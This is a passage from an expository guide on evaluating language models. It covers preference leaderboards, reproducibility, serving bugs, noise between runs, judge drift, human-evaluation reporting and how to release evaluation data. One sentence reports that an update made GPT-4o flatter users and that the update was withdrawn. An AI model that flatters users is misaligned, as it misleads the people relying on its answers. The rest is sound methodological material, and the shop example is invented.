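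One response is to let readers set the weights. Dynaboard (2021) did this for measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, propose it for Arena. They sorted 135,634 votes from 2025 into 53 prompt categories, subdivided into 400 narrower ones. In their tool, users pick the relevant categories, give some extra weight and see the ranking change. Users can also read the prompts behind each result.

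The rankings differ enough between categories for separate rankings to be useful. The ranking for server and storage questions correlated with the overall ranking at above 0.93, but for data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

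Ten practitioners tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, choosing a model for a task such as a shop's customer service chatbot or a mathematics tutor. Several found prompts they didn't care about in a category that sounded right, and removed them. One disregarded a Kimi model's 100% win rate because it was based on so few votes, a common problem with narrow categories. The participants liked seeing the reasons for a ranking, but the study didn't check whether the models they picked did the job better than the overall leader would have.

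Custom weights also can't correct errors in the votes themselves. Jung and colleagues looked at mathematics prompts where two automatic judges agreed that exactly one answer was correct, and found that voters had picked it only 74% of the time. Doubling the weight of mathematics therefore also doubles the weight of votes for well-presented wrong answers. The researchers would like users to choose the measure as well, such as correctness for mathematics and preference for writing. They also warn that users may choose weights that reflect a narrow goal or their organisation's biases.

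A user can also adjust the weights until a favourite wins. Writing them down before looking at the results prevents this. It also helps to work out how far the weights could move before the winner changed. Suppose the shop cares only about chat, where Olmo scores 69.1 and Qwen 75.6, and instruction following, where their averages are 81.0 and 61.9. If w is the weight on instruction following, Olmo's lead is

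19.1w − 6.5(1 − w)

which is positive when w is above about 25%. The shop doesn't need to settle on an exact weight, only to decide whether following instructions matters at least a third as much as chat.

Some results should stay out of the average. If the shop can tolerate wrong refund promises in at most one conversation in 1,000, a model that makes them more often is unsuitable, however pleasant its replies are. In a weighted average, a high enough chat score could make up for those wrong promises. The shop should apply its limits first and use weights only to choose among the models that pass.

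A profile brings its own risk of error, because a long list of results will usually contain something alarming. Suppose preference training changed nothing, and each of 16 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference anyway. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

A developer who finds a bad result on one of 16 tests should try a second test of the same skill before changing the training. If scores have dropped on several tests of that skill, the loss is much more likely to be real.

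## Getting the same result twice

Before concluding that training lowered a model's score, a developer should run the same test on the same model again. The score often changes by a point or so, and sometimes by far more, for reasons unrelated to the training.

*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) points out that researchers use "reproducible" inconsistently to mean several different things. The shop, whose raters preferred the new version in 55% of comparisons, could check that result in three ways. First, it could rerun the same scoring script on the stored verdicts. This should give exactly 55%, and any other number means someone made a mistake. Second, it could repeat the test with 500 new messages and new raters. Each result would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so two properly run tests could easily differ by 6 points, and a second result of 50% wouldn't be surprising. Third, it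 could ignore votes and count how many customers write in again about the same problem. That can't reproduce the 55%, but it can support the conclusion that the new version serves customers better.

*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) draws a related distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. A second test that gave 58% would not reproduce the shop's value, but it would reproduce the finding that raters prefer the new version.

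### The model behind the name

A commercial model's name can refer to different systems on different days. For example, GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed three times within a week in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made the model flatter users. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that language researchers admit to, quotes a paper warning that its GPT-4 results may be hard to reproduce if the service changes.

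Many providers offer pinned versions of their models, which have a date in the name and which the provider promises not to change. An evaluator should use one where possible and record its name and the day of the test. That promise usually covers the model's parameters, but the provider may still change the software that runs the model, and will eventually withdraw the version. The evaluator should therefore store every answer so that it can still be graded after the version is withdrawn.

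Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but the download includes more than the weights, and developers sometimes correct the other files after release. So two people who download the same model a month apart may get different results, and they should record the exact revision they used.

### Chat templates and Kimi K2

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with special markers showing who wrote each part. The chat template is the code that assembles this text. A mistake in the template can make a good model perform badly without producing an error message.

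vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. vLLM is open-source software for running language models on a server, and the model was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test sends 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls outside tools in the correct form. On Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid calls and no invalid ones. On vLLM it made only 218 valid calls, less than a fifth as many.

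The engineer who investigated found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security, it gives a template only the options that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared this one. Without the marker, the model tended to carry on the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- Some earlier messages in the conversations had no text. vLLM turned the empty text into a small data structure, and the template printed that structure's code in the prompt.
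- The program that reads tool calls expected names of the form "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the program failed and threw the call away.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the model attempted 1,325 calls on vLLM, of which 1,007 (76%) were valid. Some of the invalid calls were to a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting what the model can write, so the model's perfect record there is partly due to this restriction. Lambert reports a 99.9% success rate after the fixes, but that is the share of all 4,000 requests that completed, whether or not they involved a tool.

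Moonshot has since released software for checking other companies' installations, along with its own scores and settings for comparison, as described in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version of the tool-calling check, which sends a fixed set of prompts to an installation and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's service. A match shows that the installation behaves like Moonshot's, though both could still call the wrong tool. For its next major model, Kimi K3, Moonshot replaced the usual text template with a program that writes the exact control markers, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

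Other faults can look like bad answers. *The Benchmark Gap*, by the hosting company Fireworks AI, reports that on the day Kimi K2.5 launched, the company's overloaded gateway returned empty replies marked as successful. Because the replies weren't marked as errors, users' software didn't try again. A benchmark running that day would have counted each empty reply as a wrong answer. Evaluators should count blank and cut-off answers before they look at the score.

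### Noise between runs

Reasoning models usually perform best at a temperature above zero, so their answers vary from run to run. While developing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute ran 14 models three times on each test and averaged the models' standard deviations for each test. Lambert reports the results. The last column below shows how far apart two models' scores must be, with one result each, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

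| Test | Standard deviation | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 1.48 points | 4.1 points |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 runs | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 runs | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.22 | 0.6 |

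Lambert's rule of thumb is to treat a gap of about one point between the scores in two press releases as noise. On GPQA, even a three-point gap could be noise, but on MMLU, sampling alone would rarely produce a one-point gap.

The number of questions explains much of why scores vary more between runs on some benchmarks than on others. GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a small Qwen model five times and found a standard deviation of 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond, against 0.14 on the much longer MMLU-Pro.

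Averaging k independent runs divides this noise by the square root of k. On GPQA, four runs would reduce the noise from 1.48 points to 0.74, and 16 runs would reduce it to 0.37. The LiveCodeBench figure is already an average of ten runs, so a single run would vary by about 0.9 points.

More runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. The total standard error is

√(prompt error² + run error² / k)

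If the prompt error is 3 points and the run error is 1.48, the total error is 3.3 points with one run, 3.1 with four and 3.0 with a hundred. After the first few runs, money is better spent on new questions. More runs help decide which of two models does better on these questions, but they can't show that it would also do better on others. Lambert notes that one thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000, so repeating everything is often unaffordable.

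Training involves chance too. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 E2B three times with different random seeds and found that scores on four tests had standard deviations of up to 1.2 points. This variation includes noise from both testing and training. A developer needs several training runs to recommend a training method and not just one model that it produced.

### Settings that change the score

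Laboratories test models with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 at a temperature of 0.6. Moonshot used 1.0 for its reference scores, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. A model that reaches the token limit while still reasoning gets no credit because it never gives an answer.

Time limits have the same effect on agents. Lambert cites reruns of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, in which allowing three to five times as much time raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. The choice of harness can matter even more. On one environment from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. This is an extreme case, but it shows why an agent's score means little without a description of its harness.

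Evaluators who run a test several times can also summarise the runs in different ways. If a model solves a task in 3 of 10 tries, its average score is 30%. Its chance of solving the task at least once in five tries, usually written pass@5, is estimated as

1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 92%

where C(7, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the seven failures, and C(10, 5) the number of ways to choose five of the ten tries. A higher temperature can lower the average and still raise the chance of at least one success, so the setting that looks best depends on which figure the evaluator reports.

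### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where they always pick the most likely next token and so should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

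The cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A language model's answer to the same request can change with how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on traffic. The software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, which can change the answer when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines found that a model answering the same batch of requests always gives the same results, so the variation doesn't come from parts of the graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable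 order, as people often assume.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some tuning. It doesn't guarantee the same answers on a different graphics processor or a different version of the software.

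A test that gives the same score every time isn't necessarily more accurate. If two answers to a question are almost equally likely, making the arithmetic deterministic causes the model to give the same one in every run, and the score reflects that arbitrary choice. Deterministic arithmetic is most useful for finding bugs, because any change in the output then has a traceable cause. Averaging over several runs is usually better for estimating how good a model is.

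### Finding the answer in the text

When a test has an answer key, a program must first find the final answer in the model's response. A strict program accepts only a set form, such as a number after the words "The answer is". A flexible one looks for any plausible answer.

The choice of extraction method can make almost no difference to the score. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports 94.16% on the GSM8K mathematics test with flexible extraction and 94.09% with strict. Splitting the work among the processors differently gave 93.86% and 93.71%, which is also within ordinary noise. But Lambert cites formatting mismatches that cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Repeating the test won't expose such a fault, because the grading program makes the same mistake every time. Reading 20 of the answers marked wrong usually will. If the evaluator has stored the answers, a corrected program can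 regrade them without running the model again.

### When the judge changes

An automatic judge is also a model that its owner can update or withdraw, and evaluators sometimes replace it themselves. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4.1, which they considered more reliable and which cut the cost by about 90%. These are good reasons, but scores from the two judges aren't comparable, although both appear under the name AlpacaEval.

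Storing the models' answers lets an evaluator study the judge separately from the models. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) did this for models adapted to imaginary users, with a judge playing each user. When the judge compared the same answers again, it mostly kept its clear preferences, but which pairs got a clear verdict changed more. The main pattern of preferences also held when a judge from another model family, gpt-5-mini, assessed the same answers. The verdicts were more sensitive to the judge's instructions. Rewording the description of one user raised the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers from 49.4% to 73.4%.

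Suppose the shop's assistant won 54% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent in January. By June the January judge is no longer available, and the latest version wins 60% under a new judge. If the shop kept January's 500 pairs of answers and the verdicts on them, it can have the new judge compare the same pairs. If the January version wins 58% this time, four of the six points come from the change of judge, and the other two are too few to count as an improvement with 500 messages.

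Where judging everything again would cost too much, an evaluator can use an overlap set, a random sample of old pairs that both the old and new judges have assessed. The sample shouldn't be too small. If the judges disagree on 12% of pairs and the win rate shifts by four points, the standard error of that shift is 3.4 points with 100 pairs and still 1.5 points with 500. The shift can also differ from model to model, for the same reason that a judge's error rates can. An overlap set works for human raters too, whose standards may have risen since the first evaluation.

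### ReproHum

Researchers who want to repeat a human evaluation need a full account of who the raters were and what they did, because they can't reuse an exact version of a rater as they can with software. The ReproHum project aimed to learn which features of a human evaluation make its results easier to reproduce. It planned to choose published experiments that differed in the number of raters, their training or expertise, and the difficulty of the task. Several laboratories would repeat each experiment, first under the same conditions and then with deliberate changes, such as using a five-point scale instead of a seven-point one.

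In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues explain why the plan failed. They found 177 candidate papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded unsuitable ones, including any that needed doctors as raters or more than $2,000 in payments. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5% had published enough information for others to repeat the study. In 59 papers the number of raters was unclear, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were.

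The researchers then wrote to all 116 sets of authors and received replies for 39% of the papers. Many who replied no longer had the material, most often because they had left a student post and nobody had kept the files. The researchers obtained full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers. They chose six to repeat and found flaws in five during preparation. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, later reported flaws in every experiment selected. Some experimenters had shown raters the wrong system's outputs, some had excluded participants without a preset rule, and some had published incorrect numbers.

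So Belz and colleagues now correct and standardise an experiment, have it run twice, and compare the two new results with each other. This measures how reproducible a careful version of the study is, but it can't show whether the original result was right.

To measure how close two results are, the project's researchers use a coefficient of variation instead of a verdict of success or failure. *RecourseBench* (2026) gives the formula as

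CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

where n is the number of results, m their average and s* their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. With only two results, this comes to almost exactly the gap between them divided by their average. Win rates of 60% and 55% give 5/57.5, or 8.7%. The figure depends on where the scale starts. Average grades of 3.0 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 give about 15%, but on a scale from 0 to 4 the same grades become 2.0 and 2.5 and give 22%. Researchers should shift every scale to start at zero before comparing studies.

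Close agreement between the original and repeated results isn't enough if the experiment was too weak. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a study in which people rated the fluency of generated text. It also tried a broader group of raters, asked the same raters again at a different time, and changed the definition of fluency. The study could be rerun, but the paper concluded that the original had collected too few ratings for meaningful comparisons and that the task was probably ambiguous.

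Recent work suggests that this problem is common. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of researchers' views, notes that otherwise identical experiments can give different results because they sample different items or raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common measures. The shop can often make up for having few ratings per item by using more messages, but researchers with a small, fixed test set need more raters.

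Reporting may have improved a little. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that 23% left out the number of raters, compared with about half in ReproHum's older sample. But the two groups chose their papers differently, and Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. Only around half of the 284 papers included the raters' instructions. Mistakes in reported numbers are also easy to make. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* gives the agreement among its own readers on yes-or-no questions as 73% in its model reporting paragraph, but as 81% in its methods section.

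### What shared software can fix

Evaluators don't have to write all this machinery themselves. Three widely used tools standardise different parts of a test.

| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OLMES (Allen Institute for AI) | Prompt wording, worked examples and scoring rules for a set of standard tests | Serving software and hardware |
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Shared definitions of many tests, including how to extract answers | Options the user selects, such as the chat template and the number of examples |
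| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | A common structure for tests, including tests of agents, and detailed logs | Which prompts, tools and graders to use |

Evaluators cannot stop a company from changing a commercial model or judge. Two people who report using lm-evaluation-harness may also have used different releases or options, so each should publish the exact version and command.

*OLMES* (2024) tested how much its fixed wording matters. It changed some punctuation, added a blank line and replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer", and separately swapped three of the five worked examples. Successful models were generally robust to these changes. However, the changes were small variations on one sensible format, and a format that conflicts with a model's training can still greatly lower its score.

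Companies train their strongest models in a particular harness, and Lambert warns that testing them in another, as a common standard may require, understates what they can do. Letting each developer choose its own settings avoids this, but then a difference in scores may come from the settings. If the budget allows, an evaluator should run each model once under common settings and once under those its developer recommends. If the models rank differently in the two runs, the ranking depends on the settings.

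## What to publish with a result

If the shop announces only that raters preferred its new assistant 55% of the time, outsiders can't tell whether the messages were typical, the raters were careful, or the arithmetic was right. Repeating the test would be expensive, and a different result wouldn't show where the first one went wrong. If the shop publishes the materials behind its score, outsiders can check them for mistakes.

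### Which errors each item exposes

| Publish | Errors an outsider can then find |
|---|---|
| All the prompts | Duplicates, a lopsided mix of subjects, overlap with training data |
| Both full answers, including blank ones | Faulty software, cut-off text, wrong answers that won |
| Every vote, with a code for the rater, the time, and the side each answer appeared on | A few raters deciding the result, position bias, mishandled ties, intervals that are too narrow |
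| Instructions, a picture of the voting screen, and how the shop recruited raters | A slanted definition of "better", a missing tie button, raters with a stake in the outcome |
| Model versions, settings and provider | Unequal conditions, a model that has since changed |
| The automatic judge's version, prompt and raw verdicts | Bias in the judge, verdicts that the software misread |
| Analysis code and rules for excluding votes | Miscalculations, exclusions chosen after seeing the result |
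| The number of variants tested, including abandoned ones | A lucky score picked from many |

Full answers are useful even when a test has an answer key. The HELM suite releases a record for each question, so Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, could rerun three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compare each question's score with the official one. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, an older open model, contained only empty answers, all scored zero. The rerun produced real answers with low scores. Someone who saw only the official total would have blamed the model. On another test, the two runs used the same recipe but had no questions in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.

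Published code can reveal mistakes that leave a score looking normal. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one in its own benchmark, which scores research reports that combine text and images. Part of the structure score depends on whether a report has the required sections. The program stores the report's section names in lower case but searches for them with capital letters, so it never finds a match and every report gets zero for that part. The overall structure scores still looked plausible because an automatic judge supplied the rest of each score.

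### A study that kept only its totals

The same researchers can no longer check their own human study. To test their automatic scoring, they had 12 annotators from the author group compare pairs of reports, with three annotators per pair. The scoring matched the majority's choice 73.5% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69.8% of the time. Only these summary figures survive, so the researchers can't tell how many pairs they used, how each annotator voted, how they handled ties, or how they calculated the 69.8%.

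These gaps make the results hard to interpret. If the annotators had two options and used them equally often, 69.8% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40, but with three equally common options it gives 0.55. The number of pairs also matters. The scoring matched people 73.5% of the time with the part that checks a report's statements against its pictures and 70.1% without it, which the paper treats as evidence that the part helps. The study used the same number of pairs for each of its 140 tasks, but that number is unknown. With one pair per task, the difference would come from about five pairs. With ten, it would come from about 48 and be much more convincing.

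A later check was too small to be conclusive. Two outside raters compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote which, and they agreed on 13. The automatic scoring matched the human verdicts only 40% of the time, down from 73.5% earlier. Some of the drop probably comes from counting ties as a separate verdict, and some may be chance. The original votes would have fitted in a small spreadsheet, but without them nobody can recalculate the earlier figure with ties counted the same way.

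The researchers kept the reports, so they could have other models judge them. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored the same 120 reports, and all three ranked the same system first.

### What outsiders learned from Arena's data

Arena has released votes both with and without the conversations behind them.

| Release | Votes | Period | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote log | 1,799,991 | April 2023 to August 2024 | None |
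| "100k" set | 106,134 | June to August 2024 | Conversations |
| "140k" set | 135,634 | April to July 2025 | Conversations |

Each row of the log gives the two models, the vote, the time and a scrambled ID for the voter. It also gives the prompt's language, the lengths of the prompt and both answers, and labels for features such as code, refusals and difficulty.

This was enough for some of the most informative research on Arena. Chen and colleagues used the voter codes to show that the same people had become harsher over time. Bakshi and colleagues needed only the votes and model names to find that people separate closely related models more clearly than the scores predict.

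Both studies would have benefited if the log had included the text. Chen and colleagues could judge the difficulty of visitors' questions only by their labels. A single language model assigned all the labels afterwards using the same criteria, so the standard didn't change between 2023 and 2024, but outsiders can't check the labels against the prompts. Bakshi and colleagues had to use the smaller sets to test whether similar wording explained their result, and the 2024 set gave them 481 pairs of models, compared with 2,650 in the log.

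Readers also can't tell from the log whether voters chose a wrong answer. Jung and colleagues needed the conversations included in the 2025 set to study this for mathematics.

Arena could make a log like this more useful by giving each distinct prompt a random code, so that researchers could follow the votes on one prompt over time without seeing its text.

Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so running its public code on that fraction can't confirm that the current leader ranks first on the full set.

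### Reasons to hold material back

The shop has a good reason not to publish every customer message, since many contain names, addresses or complaints about other people. Arena runs software over its conversations to remove personal details before sharing them, but no such software catches everything. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations contain personal details and the software finds 95% of them. The other 50 would be published with personal details in them, and the publisher can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

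Voter codes can also put voters' privacy at risk. The codes in Arena's log come from IP addresses. A standard hash function gives little protection by itself, because a computer can hash all of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches. Assigning random codes or including a secret key in the hash is safer.

The main reason to hide prompts is to prevent contamination. An operator may also want to hide its rules for detecting dishonest votes, because a cheat who knows the limits can stay just inside them. Instead of these rules, it can publish how many votes it removed for each model, which would show whether the removals favoured any of them.

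Commercial reasons for withholding information deserve more suspicion. A developer may reasonably want to keep an unreleased model secret from its rivals, but the same secrecy also hides any bad results.

### Ways to release part of the material

**Delayed release** means publishing prompts after the test has stopped using them. This protects the current test, but outsiders may find an error only after people have acted on the result. Arena can release old prompts with little risk of contamination because most of its prompts are new each day.

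**A hidden portion** gives the evaluator something to compare with the public prompts. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends keeping back part of a test for this purpose. If a model does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely reason. The hidden part has to be fairly large. Suppose the shop publishes 400 of its 500 messages and hides 100. With win rates near 55%, the difference between the two parts has a standard error of

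√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 5.6 points

so contamination would have to raise the public win rate by about 11 points before the difference was significant. With an even split, about 9 points would be enough. ISED gives another reason to hide a large share, which is that developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in July 2026 that keeps all its test data secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will test models on data they have not seen. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Complete secrecy protects best against contamination, but everyone else has to trust NIST to find faulty questions.

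**Access for auditors** lets a few people read everything under an agreement. It protects customers and prompts, and a good auditor can find almost any error in the materials. The public sees only the auditor's conclusion, so it matters who chose the auditor and whether they can publish unfavourable findings. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer. NIST's AI centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study private data without handing over copies.

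**Marker strings**, often called canary strings, are unique runs of characters that the publisher puts in every file of test prompts. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on those files. Marker strings mainly prevent accidental training on the test prompts. A dishonest developer can delete the string, and someone who copies a question into a forum post will usually leave it out.

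**Publishing votes without text** protects the prompts and most of the voters' privacy, and still allows studies like those on Arena's log. Exact times could help someone identify a voter, especially in a rare language. Rounding them to the day would still allow research on trends over months. But Chen and colleagues also tested whether a strong model in one comparison affected a person's next vote, which requires the order of the votes. Numbering each voter's votes in sequence would preserve that order without the exact times.

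The shop can combine several of these methods by publishing all the votes with random codes, releasing the messages of customers who agree, and letting an auditor read the rest. Customers who agree may have had less sensitive problems than those who refuse, so the shop should also report the win rate for each group.

### Record formats

Even evaluators who publish everything may report it in ways that are hard to compare. Published scores for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the harness, the code used to run the test, but a table of scores alone wouldn't show that.

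Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a common format and public database for results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, runs it. Each record has fields for who ran the test, the model and its provider, the generation settings, and what the score means, including whether a lower number is better. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers and individual scores. Software converts results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect to this format. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's public page with a link to the full record.

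By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Most of the results came with little documentation, based on the average share across the database's 31 source formats, with each format counted equally.

| Detail | Share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Sample size behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Provider or platform running the model | 27% |
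| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |

The gap is larger when every result counts equally, because the platform is missing or marked unknown for 98% of them. Every Eval Ever deliberately accepts incomplete records, since a strict rule would exclude most existing results. A score in the database may therefore not be reproducible.

Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format only partly supports human preference judgments. An evaluator can use it to record the models, settings and answers, and add the votes in a plain table. The evaluator can describe the raters with the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a questionnaire from text generation researchers that covers who the raters were, what they saw and how they gave their answers.

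### Official guidance in late 2026

Governments have mostly written guidance for automated tests. In January 2026, NIST opened a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for comment (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). It covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what was tested. The draft also warns that automated benchmarks work less well for subjective tasks, which include most of what preference training is meant to improve.

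In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST uses results from 22 language models to demonstrate statistical models for measuring uncertainty. Evaluators should state whether a score describes only the questions in the test or a wider population of similar questions. The shop's 55% is exact for the 500 votes it collected, but it is an uncertain estimate of what next month's customers will prefer.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That record would show whether someone had rewritten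 a judge prompt five times and kept the version that favoured their model. The document also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible.

Two newer NIST drafts cover other topics. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers general templates. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), which opened for comment on November 24, covers uplift, or how much AI helps people do a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.

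ISED's guidance is the most useful of these for preference tests. ISED asks evaluators to publish the instructions they gave human raters, the judge's prompt and version, and any relationship with the model's developer. But the guidance doesn't cover individual votes or ties, so an evaluator could follow it and still lose the same information as Huang, Zhong and colleagues.

### What laboratories disclose

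Laboratories usually test their own models and vary widely in how much they publish about the tests. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT described its raters in detail, but its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update that flattered users gave no figures for the user trial.

DeepSeek's report on V4 gave its totals against Gemini 3.1 Pro: 350 wins, 162 losses and 15 ties. Readers can calculate from these that DeepSeek's win rate is 67.8% if ties count as half-wins and 68.4% if they are excluded, so the tie rule hardly matters here. If the 527 verdicts are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 72%. Readers couldn't have done either calculation from "68%" alone. They would still need the individual verdicts to check whether the lead depends on a few raters or on one kind of report.

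A system card, which a laboratory publishes with a new model, should include at least such totals for every preference test it mentions. It should also give the number and type of raters, the question they answered, the exact model versions they compared, and how many other versions the laboratory tried. Publishing these details would not expose customers' conversations or test prompts.

### A completed report

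The table below is for an invented comparison between two versions of the shop's assistant. One customer judged each of 500 messages. Two more judged 100 of them, only to measure agreement. Counting ties and "both are bad" as half-wins, the new version's win rate is

(210 + (90 + 40)/2) / 500 = 55%

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do customers prefer the November version to the September version? |
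| Population | English text messages to the shop in October 2026, without photographs |
| Prompts | 500, drawn at random from 9,200 |
| Models | Versions 2026-09-01 and 2026-11-15; same system prompt, temperature 0.7, limit of 800 tokens; no blank answers |
| Raters | 36 paid customers, 20 votes each; versions hidden, sides random |
| Wording | "Which answer would help you more?" Left, right, tie or both are bad |
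| Votes | 210 for the new version, 160 for the old, 90 ties, 40 "both are bad" |
| Win rate | 55%; 57% if only decisive votes count |
| 95% interval | 50.8% to 59.2%, from a bootstrap that draws whole raters |
| Agreement | 60%, kappa 0.41, on the 100 messages with three raters |
| Exclusions | One rater's 20 votes, under a speed rule set in advance; another customer judged those messages |
| Variants tried | Three; the shop chose this one using 200 other messages |
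| Other checks | Wrong refund promises in 4 of 500 old answers and 3 of 500 new ones |
| Interests | The shop tested its own assistant |
| Published | All 720 votes with random rater codes, the instructions, the analysis code, and the text of 180 messages whose senders agreed |
| Withheld | The other 320 messages, for privacy; an outside auditor has read them |
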